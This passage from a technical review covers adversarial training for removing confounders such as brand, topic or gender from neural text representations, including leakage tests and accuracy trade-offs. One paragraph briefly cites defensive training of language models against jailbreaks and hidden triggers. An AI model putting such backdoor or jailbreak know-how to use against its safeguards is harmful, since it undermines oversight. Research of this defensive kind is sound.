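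Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analysed gradient reversal as a game between the encoder, the outcome predictor and the adversary. They proved that ordinary gradient descent can lose its guarantee of converging if the learning rate exceeds a limit. More complex update rules removed this limit and improved results by up to 3.5 percent in less than half the training steps. These experiments tested domain adaptation, so they don't establish that the same rules produce better word lists.

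Another problem is that the reversed loss has no limit. With two equally common brands, an adversary that has learned nothing gives the correct brand a probability of 0.5, and its loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. An adversary that gives the correct brand a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. The encoder's objective therefore favours an adversary that is confidently wrong over one that guesses at chance.

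An adversary that is consistently wrong shows that the information is still in e. If it labels every premium listing as cheap and every cheap listing as premium, anyone can recover the brand by swapping the labels. Further training would correct the adversary, but the encoder would then change again, and the analyst might stop when the adversary is failing but e still reveals the brand. A poor score for the adversary is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has removed the confounder. Elazar and Goldberg found that newly trained classifiers could recover demographic attributes from e even when the adversary performed at chance.

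With three or more categories, the loss can miss information even when the adversary isn't badly wrong. Roy and Boddeti compare an adversary that gives three categories probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5 with one that gives each 0.33. If the first category is correct, both have the same loss, but the uneven probabilities suggest that the second category is unlikely. Roy and Boddeti therefore train the encoder to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible across all categories. This uncertainty does have an upper limit. With a perfect adversary, the method would be equivalent to reversing the loss, so any advantage comes from imperfect training. On photographs of faces, it reduced a later classifier's accuracy at identifying the lighting direction from 57 to 40 percent, without reducing accuracy in recognising people. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based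 Adversarial Training* (2025) also pushes an adversary's predictions towards equal probabilities.

### Independence is stricter than informativeness

Even perfect training would not quite solve the analyst's problem, because the adversary pushes e to be independent of C, while the informativeness coefficient I(L) is higher for words that improve predictions once C is known.

Suppose premium and cheap brands are equally common, and a polite phrase appears in 90 percent of premium listings and 10 percent of cheap ones. Within each brand, listings with the phrase are 20 percentage points more likely to sell well. The coefficient for the phrase is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.0036, so the phrase belongs in the lexicon if there is room for it. But the phrase's presence or absence also predicts the brand correctly 90 percent of the time. If descriptions differ only in this phrase, a representation independent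 of the brand must be the same for every listing, so the network learns nothing about politeness.

The network can also miss a word that has nothing to do with the brand. Suppose half of each brand's listings contain a joke, which raises the chance of good sales from 40 to 60 percent for the cheap brand and lowers it from 60 to 40 percent for the premium brand. The coefficient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01. But averaged over both brands, listings sell well 50 percent of the time with or without a joke, so information about the joke doesn't help a predictor that has only e.

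Giving the encoder the brand as an input would solve the problem with the joke. Xie and colleagues give their encoder the attribute along with the data. Such an encoder could record whether a listing's humour suits its brand, which predicts sales without revealing the brand. Pryzant and colleagues' adversarial encoders receive only the text.

Errors in the other direction are less of a worry, at least for the representation. If e is independent of the brand, every brand has the same mix of values of e. A difference in average sales between those values therefore can't be due to the brand, so e must help predict sales within at least one brand.

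This guarantee does not cover individual words. Suppose the premium brand writes "we recommend" and the cheap brand writes "staff pick", each in half of its listings. The encoder can treat the two phrases as equivalent, so e shows that a listing contains a recommendation but not which brand made it. Each phrase still identifies the brand perfectly, so a lexicon containing both could have a high I(L) but would fail the original aim of choosing words unrelated to the confounder.

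### The cost in accuracy

Removing a confounder that helps predict the outcome makes the predictions less accurate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the error for yes-or-no outcomes and two groups. If the predictions are independent of the group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their rates of positive outcomes.

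In the earlier example, 80 percent of premium listings and 20 percent of cheap ones sell well. Independence requires the network to predict that the same share r of each brand's listings will sell well. The error rate on premium listings is then at least |r − 0.8|, because each wrong prediction changes the predicted share by only one listing. Likewise, the error rate on cheap listings is at least |r − 0.2|. These bounds add up to at least 0.6 for any r, so the average error rate is at least 30 percent. A predictor that used only the brand would be wrong just 20 percent of the time.

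The limit applies even if the text contains enough information to predict every sale correctly. Zhao and Gordon also show that approximate independence reduces the loss of accuracy but does not remove it. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves a similar trade-off for continuous outcomes. If one brand's listings average 50 sales a month and another's average 10, predictions independent of the brand must have the same average for both, so the average absolute errors for the two brands add up to at least 40.

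An analyst who wants a lexicon can accept this loss of accuracy, since accuracy that came from the brand does not help the seller. But removing useful wording also lowers accuracy, and the overall error does not distinguish between the two causes. Comparing errors within each brand is more informative.

Some looser criteria avoid the conflict. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers requiring equal error rates across groups, or predictions that are independent of the group among cases with the same outcome. A perfect predictor satisfies both. But neither matches the lexicon task, which compares texts with the same confounder. Letting the final predictor use the brand alongside e would fit better. Zhao and Gordon's limit would no longer apply to its predictions, because they could differ by brand even if e did not.

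### Choosing λ and the adversary

Ganin and Lempitsky increase λ gradually, because a new adversary's gradients are mostly noise. If p is the share of training completed, they set

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

This schedule gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. Ganin and colleagues applied it only to the gradients going to the encoder. They trained the adversary at full strength from the beginning so that it would learn as fast as the outcome predictor.

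There is no standard final value of λ. The best value depends on the data and on the scale of the losses, so analysts can't simply copy it from another study. For the Amazon reviews, Ganin and colleagues tried nine values between 0.01 and 1 and most often selected about 0.31. Elazar and Goldberg tried values from 0.5 to 5 on tweets and found that above 5 the network failed to learn the main task.

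The theoretical guarantee behind domain adaptation requires the adversary to be large enough to represent every function that the outcome predictor can. Otherwise, the outcome predictor might use a pattern that the adversary can't detect. Elazar and Goldberg went well beyond this minimum, trying adversaries with 500 to 8,000 hidden units and also several adversaries at once, each with a different random initialization.

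The adversary's loss is cross-entropy for a categorical confounder such as brand, and usually squared error for a continuous one such as price. Measuring price in cents instead of dollars makes the squared error 10,000 times as large, so the analyst should standardize the confounder before choosing λ.

An adversary trained with squared error can also miss information about price that remains in e. The best such adversary predicts the average price given e, so the encoder can defeat it by making that average the same for every value of e. Suppose one style of description appears only on mid-priced items, and another appears equally often on very cheap and very expensive ones. If the average price is the same for both styles, the adversary can't improve on a constant guess, even though knowing the style narrows down the price considerably.

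Splitting price into two classes, as in the 2017 network, has the opposite weakness, because e can still encode price differences within each class. Using several price bands with a cross-entropy loss would catch both patterns, although each band would have fewer examples.

### Pretrained language models

Pryzant and colleagues trained their encoders on the task data. An analyst today would more likely start from a pretrained language model, whose representations may already contain much information about brand and style. Retraining all of the model's parameters takes a lot of compute. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which studies what outsiders can infer from the vectors that language models produce when summarising text, discusses gradient reversal alongside LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. If the two were combined, the reversed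 gradient would change only the added parameters, which may not be enough to remove a confounder that the fixed parameters encode in many places.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) compared training methods for defending language models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and hidden triggers. Like the Adversarial Selector, its method trains a network against a classifier of the network's internal representations. Alternating between training the classifier and training the main network worked better than gradient reversal.

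The paper's likely explanation is that the encoder and the adversary need large gradients at opposite times. When the adversary assigns probability p to the correct one of two brands, the gradient of its loss with respect to its output score has size 1 − p, which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. An adversary that is already right needs only a small gradient, but the encoder gets the same small gradient just when e reveals the brand most clearly. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) describes the same weakness in gradient reversal.

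Ganin and Lempitsky had considered a remedy in which the encoder minimises the adversary's loss with the labels swapped. The gradient then has size p, so it is largest when the adversary is most confident. They saw no significant improvement on images, but the problem may be worse with a pretrained model, where an adversary could become confident within a few steps.

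## Confounders that were never recorded

Adversarial training needs the confounder's value for every training text. Rakuten records each listing's vendor and price, but many datasets don't record the confounder, and the analyst may not even be able to list its possible values.

Kumar and colleagues, in *Topics to Avoid*, studied native-language identification, which means identifying a writer's first language from their English text. They wanted a classifier to use signs of style, such as unusual prepositions. But people on forums about Europe often write about their own country, so an ordinary classifier learns to label writers who mention Sweden as Swedish. In one Reddit post, a Swedish speaker discussed Polish history and made the grammatical error "we would been". The ordinary classifier labelled the writer Polish.

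Topic is related to both a post's text and its writer's native language, so it can mislead a classifier. It isn't a confounder in the strict causal sense, because it doesn't cause anyone's native language. Nobody had recorded the topics of the posts, so Kumar and colleagues built a proxy for them from the words.

### Turning word scores into topics

The proxy starts from a log-odds score, lo(w, y), which measures how strongly the word w is associated with writers whose native language is y. On Reddit, the highest-scoring words for Swedish included "stockholm" and "malmo", and those for French included "sarkozy" and "macron". The function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1, and dividing by the total over the vocabulary turns the results into probabilities:

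p(w | y) = σ(lo(w, y)) / Σᵥ σ(lo(v, y))

A text with words w₁ to wₙ then gets a share for each language,

t_y ∝ p(y) × p(w₁ | y) × … × p(wₙ | y)

scaled so that the shares add up to one. If every language has the same number of texts, p(y) makes no difference. With ten languages, each text has a distribution over ten "topics", one per language.

Suppose the only languages are Swedish and Finnish, and "stockholm" scores 3 for Swedish and −3 for Finnish. The function σ converts these scores to 0.95 and 0.05. If the vocabulary totals are equal and no other word in the post favours either language, one mention of Stockholm makes the post's topic 95 percent Swedish.

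Suppose "the" scores 0.1 for Swedish and −0.1 for Finnish, because Finnish has no articles and Finnish speakers sometimes leave them out in English. Each "the" multiplies the odds of the Swedish topic by only about 1.1, but thirty of them multiply the odds by 20, as much as one mention of Stockholm. The proxy therefore counts a grammatical habit as a topic, and an encoder trained to remove the proxy has to remove the habit too. One of the highest-scoring words for German on Reddit was "also", which looks more like a habit of phrasing than a topic.

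The calculation is naive Bayes, a standard text classifier, applied to native language, so the adversary's target is a rough guess at the outcome. If that guess were always right, a representation independent of it would contain no information about native language. In practice the guess is often wrong, so some useful information can survive.

Kumar and colleagues also tried latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which finds topics by grouping words that tend to occur in the same documents. They preferred log-odds partly because LDA's topics can include useful markers of native language, but their log-odds proxy can include such markers too.

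### Training the adversary and the encoder in turn

The network is a bidirectional LSTM with attention, similar to the encoders that Pryzant and colleagues used. The encoder and the outcome predictor first train without an adversary, learning to identify native languages until they stop improving. By then, e contains a lot of information about topics.

Kumar and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train an adversary to predict the topic distribution t from e. Once the adversary is accurate, they freeze it and train the encoder and outcome predictor to minimise

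CE(c(e), Y) + CE(adv(e), U)

Here CE is cross-entropy, c is the outcome predictor, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K topics probability 1/K. Training repeats these two stages for a number of rounds chosen using validation data.

The second term is lowest when the adversary assigns every topic the same probability. With two topics, an output of 0.99 and 0.01 gives a loss of 2.31, whichever topic is correct, while an even split gives 0.69. The encoder therefore can't reduce its loss by making the adversary confidently wrong, although it can under gradient reversal. Training the two in turn also lets the adversary catch up with the encoder before the encoder changes again.

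The procedure still failed at first. The adversary's output was uniform at the end of each encoder stage, but after retraining, the adversary could predict the topics accurately again. The words that most influenced the network were the same as before the encoder stage.

The encoder was trained against one frozen adversary, so it could make that adversary fail by moving the information to another part of the representation e. Suppose e consists of two numbers, and the first is high when a post mentions Sweden. The adversary learns to use the first number. The encoder can then make that number constant and put the same information in the second, where the outcome predictor can still use it. Retraining the adversary makes it use the second number and ignore the first, so the encoder can move the information back.

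Kumar and colleagues prevent this by keeping old adversaries. In each round, they train a new adversary and add it to a pool. At every step of the encoder stage, they pick one adversary from the pool at random. In the example, the pool would soon contain one adversary that uses the first number and another that uses the second, so information stored in either number could be detected. The idea comes from experience replay in reinforcement learning, where a system trains on stored examples of its past experience as well as new ones.

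Elazar and Goldberg's simultaneous adversaries all trained on the current encoder, so when the encoder began to encode the information differently, they could all adapt to the new encoding and lose the ability to detect the old one. A pool retains adversaries trained on older encodings, but it covers only encodings that some earlier adversary found. A representation with hundreds of numbers can encode the information in many other ways, and Kumar and colleagues did not report how well a newly trained classifier could predict the topics from the final representation.

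### Accuracy on essays and Reddit posts

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The TOEFL data consist of English essays by applicants to American universities, covering 11 native languages with 1,000 training essays each. Every essay answers one of eight prompts. They left out each prompt in turn, used its essays as the out-of-domain test, and averaged the eight results. The Reddit data cover ten native languages and include about 260,000 training posts from forums about Europe. The 32,000 out-of-domain posts come from unrelated forums.

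| Training method | TOEFL, in domain | TOEFL, out of domain | Reddit, in domain | Reddit, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| Gradient reversal, log-odds topics | 12.7 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 15.7 |
| Alternating, LDA topics | 59.1 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| Alternating, log-odds topics | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

The figures are the percentages of texts for which the classifier predicted the right language. Random guessing would be right about 9 percent of the time on the essays and 10 percent on Reddit. Gradient reversal did little better than guessing on the essays, so the network had hardly learned the main task. Kumar and colleagues found the method unstable and sensitive to its settings, and suggest it suits categories such as gender better than a continuous target such as a topic distribution.

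On the essays, alternating training raised out-of-domain accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and barely lowered in-domain accuracy. On Reddit, it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points in domain and 2.8 points out of domain. *Topics to Avoid* nevertheless concludes that the model generalises better. Its main Reddit comparison leaves out the classifier with no adversary, whose results appear earlier in the paper. The research group, Tsvetshop, repeats the conclusion on its web page *Demoting Spurious Confounds in Text Classification*.

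A partial defence is that the out-of-domain posts also contain the confounder, since people mention their home countries even on forums that have nothing to do with Europe. Masking the 20 words most strongly associated with each language lowered the ordinary classifier's out-of-domain accuracy from 25.7 to 21.0 percent. A classifier that had stopped using those words would lose some accuracy on this test even if it had learned style perfectly.

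Masking words in the test posts is therefore a better check of what the classifiers rely on. The last column below shows a simpler alternative, a classifier that has no adversary and was also trained on masked posts. Each cell gives the in-domain accuracy first.

| Words masked per language | No adversary | Alternating training | No adversary, trained on masked posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 / 25.7 | 48.8 / 22.9 | – |
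| 20 | 32.8 / 21.0 | 38.7 / 21.6 | 38.7 / 21.9 |
| 50 | 31.6 / 20.4 | 36.2 / 21.5 | 36.4 / 21.4 |
| 200 | 28.5 / 18.7 | 31.9 / 20.4 | 34.7 / 20.8 |

With 20 words masked, the ordinary classifier lost 19.7 points in domain and the adversarially trained one lost 10.1. So alternating training roughly halved the dependence on these words, but ten points is still a large loss for a classifier meant to ignore them.

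Training on masked posts without an adversary matched alternating adversarial training in domain when 20 words were masked, and beat it by 2.8 points when 200 were. The comparison slightly favours masking, because the adversarially trained network had never seen masked text. Even so, the Reddit results give little reason to prefer an adversary when the confounder shows up mainly in a list of words that can be deleted. An adversary should help more when the confounder is spread over many weak cues, but this experiment did not test that case.

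### Guessing an attribute that is missing

Sometimes the analyst knows which attribute is missing. For example, a researcher who predicts where Twitter users live may suspect that gender is a confounder but have no record of it. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) trained a separate classifier on users whose gender was known, then used it to guess the gender of everyone else.

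Their method controls for the confounder without adversarial training, by adding it to a regression on word counts and averaging the predictions over its possible values. Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, had already used this method with a recorded confounder and raised accuracy from 60 to 81 percent in one setting.

Wrong guesses about the confounder weaken the adjustment. Landeiro and Culotta measured this by deliberately corrupting some of the confounder's known values. With correct values, the adjustment raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.79 to 0.85 on test data where the confounder and outcome were only weakly related. The benefit shrank quickly as errors increased. The classifier was much less robust with 20 percent of the values wrong, since the standard deviation of its F1 scores was 0.062, compared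 with 0.028 when all the values were correct.

Errors in a confounder's labels make the confounder look less important than it is. Suppose gender and location have a correlation of 0.8, with equal numbers in every category. If 20 percent of the gender labels are wrong at random, the correlation in the data falls to 0.48. The regression then gives too little weight to gender and too much to the words associated with it. Landeiro and Culotta used the gender classifier's error rate to estimate the true correlation, then changed some of the classifier's guesses to bring the correlation in the data closer to that estimate.

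If the gender classifier that supplies the adversary's guessed labels relies on a few obvious words, the encoder can prevent the adversary from predicting those labels by discarding the words. Gender can still be predicted from e through other wording that the classifier never learned to use.

### Discovering confounders that shift

A classifier that relies on a confounder does the most harm when the confounder's relation to the outcome changes. In the earlier example, listings with "luxury" sold well 74 percent of the time because most of them were premium. If demand reversed, so that 20 percent of premium listings and 80 percent of cheap ones sold well, the figure would fall to 26 percent, and a classifier that had learned to predict good sales from "luxury" would be wrong about three quarters of the time on those listings.

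*Discovering and Controlling for Latent Confounds in Text Classification* (Landeiro, Tran and Culotta, 2019) uses the term "confounding shift" for a change in a confounder's relation to the outcome between the training and test data. Its method uses a neural topic model to find topics that differ between the two sets of texts, then trains a classifier adversarially to be invariant to those topics. It did better than a leading domain adaptation method and was competitive with methods that are given the confounders in advance.

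Comparing texts from the two settings avoids a weakness of the log-odds proxy, which picks up any wording associated with the outcome. A grammatical habit that is equally common in both sets of texts gives the topic model no basis for selecting it. But the method needs texts from the new setting, and it can miss a confounder that stays the same. If premium brands sell better in both the training and test data, the comparison will not reveal brand as a confounder. This would have little effect on predicting sales in the test data, but it would matter to a seller who wants to know which words to copy.

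No method can correct for a hidden confounder that leaves no trace in the data. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* addresses prediction when the distribution of an unobserved confounder changes, and notes that earlier methods needed several additional variables to identify the confounder. Analysts should therefore first check whether they already have a usable record of it, which the source of each text often provides. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) provides software for testing and improving text classifiers when the relation between source and outcome changes.

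When a network identifies the confounders itself, the analyst also needs to be able to inspect them. Li, Culotta and Mattei (2025) analysed more than 600,000 reviews of American schools in *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings*. They added tools for describing the discovered confounders and tuned the model to reduce over-adjustment, in which controlling for too much removes part of the effect under study.

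### Searching comments for gender bias

Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, used a proxy for hidden confounders together with two other controls. They trained a network to predict whether a Facebook comment was addressed to a man or a woman. They argue that a comment is likely to contain bias if it still indicates the addressee's gender after the analyst has controlled for explanations other than bias. The data included 13.9 million replies to 412 members of the US Congress and 10.7 million replies to 105 other public figures, such as actresses and tennis players.

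One innocent reason is the post a comment replies to. A remark about someone's appearance means something different under the post "Do I look ok?" than under one about tennis. Field and Tsvetkov could observe the posts, so they controlled for them by propensity matching. They used a separate network to estimate the probability that a woman had written each post. They then paired women's posts with men's posts that had nearly the same probability, discarded unmatched posts, and kept equal numbers of comments for the two posts in each pair. This cut the training data from 6.9 million comments to 256,000 for politicians, and from 4.2 million to 77,000 for public figures.

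Matching can't control for the addressees' other traits. The data contain nine female tennis players and only one male, so "tennis" predicts a woman, but nobody could list every such trait or find a man to match each woman. Instead, Field and Tsvetkov used alternating training with log-odds topics, giving each addressee a separate topic, whereas Kumar and colleagues had one topic per label. A state's name is strongly associated with its senator, so the adversary can detect it, while a word that people use slightly more often to all women is only weakly associated with each woman.

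That makes the proxy less likely to remove the signal of interest, but it still could. Adding up the topic shares of all the women gives a guess at the addressee's gender. A representation that contained no information about the topics would therefore contain none about that guess.

The researchers also replaced 66 openly gendered terms, such as "woman", with neutral ones, and removed addressees' names. They then tested the network on comments to people who did not appear in the training data.

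| Controls | Public figures, accuracy | Politicians, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement only | 63.8 | 73.2 |
| With adversary | 65.1 | 77.1 |
| With matching | 56.0 | 46.7 |
| With matching and adversary | 59.7 | 51.4 |
| Always guessing the more common gender | 64.1 | 82 |

The adversary raised accuracy in every comparison, which Field and Tsvetkov take as evidence that the network had learned more about women in general and less about particular people. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only one version beat always guessing the more common gender, and by one point. For politicians without matching, the network identified 22.4 percent of comments to women without the adversary and 13.4 percent with it, so accuracy rose because the network guessed "man" more often. The gain for public figures with matching is more convincing, because both precision and recall improved.

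Low accuracy can be the right result, since comments with no bias should reveal nothing about gender once the other clues are gone. Field and Tsvetkov added a test on 1,604 reports of microaggressions, or subtle slights, of which 704 concerned gender and the rest concerned race or other attributes. They checked whether the network predicted a female addressee for the reports about gender. With matching and the adversary, accuracy was 57.0 percent after training on public figures and 49.9 percent after training on politicians. Random guessing scored 49.8 percent, but labelling every report as unrelated to gender would have scored 56.1 percent. The highest accuracy, 64.2 percent, came from training on politicians with neither matching nor an adversary, so the test provides little evidence that these controls help to find bias.

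Field and Tsvetkov took the 500 test comments that the network most confidently classed as addressed to women, deleted one word at a time, and measured how much the prediction changed. In comments to public figures, the most influential words included "beautiful", "love" and "sexo". In comments to politicians, they were more varied and included "force", "situation" and "family". When they repeated this with training comments, the influential words also included the names of states, which the adversary should have taught the encoder to ignore.

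## Checking whether the confounder can still be recovered

After adversarial training, the analyst freezes the encoder and uses it to compute a representation e for each text. The analyst then trains a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the confounder from e alone, and tests it on held-out texts chosen so that every combination of outcome and confounder is equally common. If the attacker does better than chance, e still contains information about the confounder.

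The attacker can train for as long as necessary on a fixed representation, whereas the adversary trained while the encoder was changing. The test texts must be new because a network with thousands of parameters can memorise the brand of each training listing. High accuracy on those listings would look like leakage even if e were random noise.

Balance matters because the attacker could otherwise guess the confounder from the outcome. In the earlier example, 80 percent of premium listings and 20 percent of cheap ones sell well. Suppose e encodes only whether a listing will sell well. An attacker that guesses "premium" for every good seller and "cheap" for the rest is then right 80 percent of the time. When all four combinations are equally common, the same guesses are right 50 percent of the time.

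For an attribute with two equally common values, the sensible measure of leakage is how far the attacker's accuracy is from 50 percent in either direction, because swapping the predicted labels turns low accuracy into high accuracy. In one experiment by Elazar and Goldberg, an attacker predicted the gender of Twitter users with 42.8 percent accuracy, which becomes 57.2 percent with the labels swapped. With 10,000 test tweets, chance would rarely move the accuracy more than one percentage point from 50.

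### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on two tasks, predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative and predicting whether it mentioned another user. They used the emojis in each tweet to label it as positive or negative, and deleted the emojis and user names from the text. The attributes to hide were the author's race, gender and age (18 to 34, or 35 and over).

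The race labels came from a corpus whose creators inferred them from each author's location and wording, so they are closer to dialect labels. Annotators assigned the gender and age labels for 436 users by looking at their LinkedIn profiles. Each dataset had at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced for both outcome and attribute.

The encoder was a one-layer LSTM without attention, and its last hidden state was used as e. The adversary and the attacker had the same design, with one hidden layer, and were trained on the same tweets, so any advantage the attacker had must have come from training after the encoder was finished. The table gives accuracy in percent.

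| Outcome and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Outcome, no adversary | Outcome, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

For the sentiment encoder, the adversary predicted race with 49.0 percent accuracy, while the attacker reached 56.0 percent. The attacker reached 59.7 percent on 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder. Adversarial training removed more than half of the race leakage from the sentiment encoder but only about a sixth of the gender leakage from the mention encoder.

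General-purpose encoders can leak much more. Elazar and Goldberg also attacked DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. The attacker identified race with 84.7 percent accuracy, about the same as a network trained only to predict race from the text (83.9 percent).

They then tried to strengthen the adversary. The next table gives leakage as the distance from 50 percent, in percentage points. The standard adversary has 300 hidden units and λ = 1, and the other rows change one setting at a time.

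| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Standard | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 500 hidden units | 6.7 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| 8,000 hidden units | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| λ = 3 | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Five adversaries | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Using five adversaries was the only change here that reduced leakage in all three columns, and it lowered the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8 percent. It also made training less stable, with sentiment accuracy staying at chance for the first five passes through the data. With ten adversaries, the network never learned to predict sentiment. No single adversary size worked best in every case, and the largest left more information about age than using no adversary.

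### Where the information was

Elazar and Goldberg looked for the source of the leak by swapping the word vectors and LSTMs of two sentiment encoders, one trained without an adversary (unprotected) and one trained with five (protected). The attacker predicted race with 59.3 percent accuracy when unprotected word vectors were combined with the protected LSTM, and with 67.8 percent accuracy when protected word vectors were combined with the unprotected LSTM, so most of the leakage came from the LSTM. The contributions of the two parts do not simply add up, because accuracy was only 64.5 percent for the fully unprotected encoder.

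Rare words also contributed. The researchers repeated the sentiment experiment ten times. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82 percent. The attribute can therefore be fairly easy to recover from some texts even when average accuracy is around 56 percent. The words in the 946 tweets were rarer than those in tweets that split the attackers evenly. Rare words probably make the attribute easier to recover because their vectors change only a few times during training, so the adversary has little effect on them. In product descriptions, a small vendor's name would be such a word.

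Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether overfitting could explain the attackers' success. The encoder and adversary might have learned to remove the attributes completely from the training tweets but not from new ones. To check, they trained attackers on 90 percent of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the other 10 percent. The attackers' accuracy was still between 58.1 and 64.3 percent, so the encoder had not removed the attributes even from its own training data.

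### Leakage among texts with the same outcome

The results so far come from training data in which outcome and attribute were unrelated. Elazar and Goldberg also trained encoders on unbalanced data, in which, for example, one group might write 80 percent of the positive tweets and 20 percent of the negative ones. They still trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets. Without an adversary, sentiment accuracy rose to 79.5 percent and the attacker's accuracy on race rose to 73.5 percent. The standard adversary reduced the attacker's accuracy to 60.6 percent, and five adversaries reduced it to 58.6 percent. Larger adversaries left it between 63.8 and 69.4 percent.

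Part of this leakage may have been unavoidable. An adversary trained on unbalanced data pushes e to be independent of race across all tweets, whereas an attacker on balanced data tests whether e reveals race among tweets with the same sentiment. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a yes-or-no outcome is related to a yes-or-no attribute, no representation can be independent of the attribute in both senses and still help predict the outcome.

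Suppose 80 of 100 premium listings sell well, and 20 of 100 cheap listings do. Let e be a single number that is 1 for half of each brand's listings and 0 for the rest, so e is independent of brand.

| | e = 1 | e = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Premium, sells well | 50 | 30 |
| Premium, sells badly | 0 | 20 |
| Cheap, sells well | 20 | 0 |
| Cheap, sells badly | 30 | 50 |

The representation is useful, because 70 percent of listings with e = 1 sell well, compared with 30 percent of those with e = 0. But among the good sellers, e is 1 for every cheap listing and for only 50 of the 80 premium ones. On data balanced for brand and sales, an attacker that guesses "cheap" whenever e = 1 is right 69 percent of the time. The balanced test therefore shows leakage of 19 points above chance, even though the adversary has fully met its training objective.

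The opposite mistake is also possible. He et al. studied chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the outcome and a chest tube, a common treatment for it, as the attribute to hide. They edited the representations with LEACE, which protects against linear classifiers. They measured attackers by AUROC, the probability that an attacker scores a random case with the attribute higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance.

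Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker reached an AUROC of 0.771, so the representation revealed more than the diagnosis did. An auditor who tested only over all patients could miss this, because the attacker's AUROC there was 0.804, below the 0.886 that knowing only the diagnosis would give. The two kinds of test disagreed much less when outcome and attribute were only weakly related, with an average difference of 0.003 across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces.

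*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fits separate linear attackers within each outcome class and also finds that low overall leakage does not imply low leakage within classes.

An analyst should run the attack on both the natural mix of texts and a balanced set. If the brand leaks on the natural mix, the adversarial training has not fully worked, though the outcome may account for the leakage. If the brand leaks only on the balanced set, the training may have worked as intended. If it leaks on both, e contains information about the brand beyond what the outcome reveals.

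### Whether attackers work on other texts

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned what the attackers had learned. They distinguished three kinds of correlation between a text and an attribute. Some hold almost everywhere, such as "as a mother" indicating a woman. Some hold only in a particular kind of text, and others are accidents of a finite dataset. An attacker uses all three, but only the first kind would affect a classifier wherever people use it.

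They repeated the experiments on gender and age, then tested the attackers on tweets by other authors in the same corpus. After adversarial training, the attackers were 53.7 percent accurate on gender and 53.5 percent on age, both significantly above chance. They then tested the same attackers on other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Accuracy on gender was between 48.3 and 52.6 percent. Accuracy on age was about 50 percent on reviews and social media posts but 55.1 percent on blogs, higher than on the original corpus.

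Attackers on the encoder trained without an adversary did no better on the new texts. Their accuracy on age fell from 67.9 percent to between 50.3 and 51.0. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage was specific to the original sample and would not bias the network's decisions on new texts. They add that the result shows only that testing within one sample is not enough, not whether adversarial training is a good method.

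The evidence has a gap, because all the attackers were trained on the original tweets. If gender shows up differently in hotel reviews, an attacker trained on reviews might recover it from the same encoder. The evidence also doesn't cover race, which leaked the most.

The objection matters less for a lexicon than for a classifier. A seller's analyst who selects words from one set of listings may include a phrase that marks a brand only in those listings, and the phrase would then fail when another seller used it. Leakage within the sample therefore still matters to the analyst, even if no attacker could recover the brand from other listings.

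### Why a classifier can be a poor guide

The adversary and the attacker are both classifiers, and using either one assumes that a classifier trained to predict the confounder will rely on features of the confounder. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption can fail even when those features alone would give perfect accuracy.

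Suppose e consists of two numbers, one that depends only on brand and one that depends only on expected sales. The premium listings are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the cheap ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the brand number identifies every brand correctly. But a common way to train a linear classifier is to choose the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. If the classifier uses only the brand number, the nearest listings are 1 from the boundary. If it gives both numbers equal weight, every listing is 1.41 from the boundary, since (1 + 1)/√2 and (3 − 1)/√2 are both 1.41. This method therefore produces a classifier that uses expected sales as well as brand, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy.

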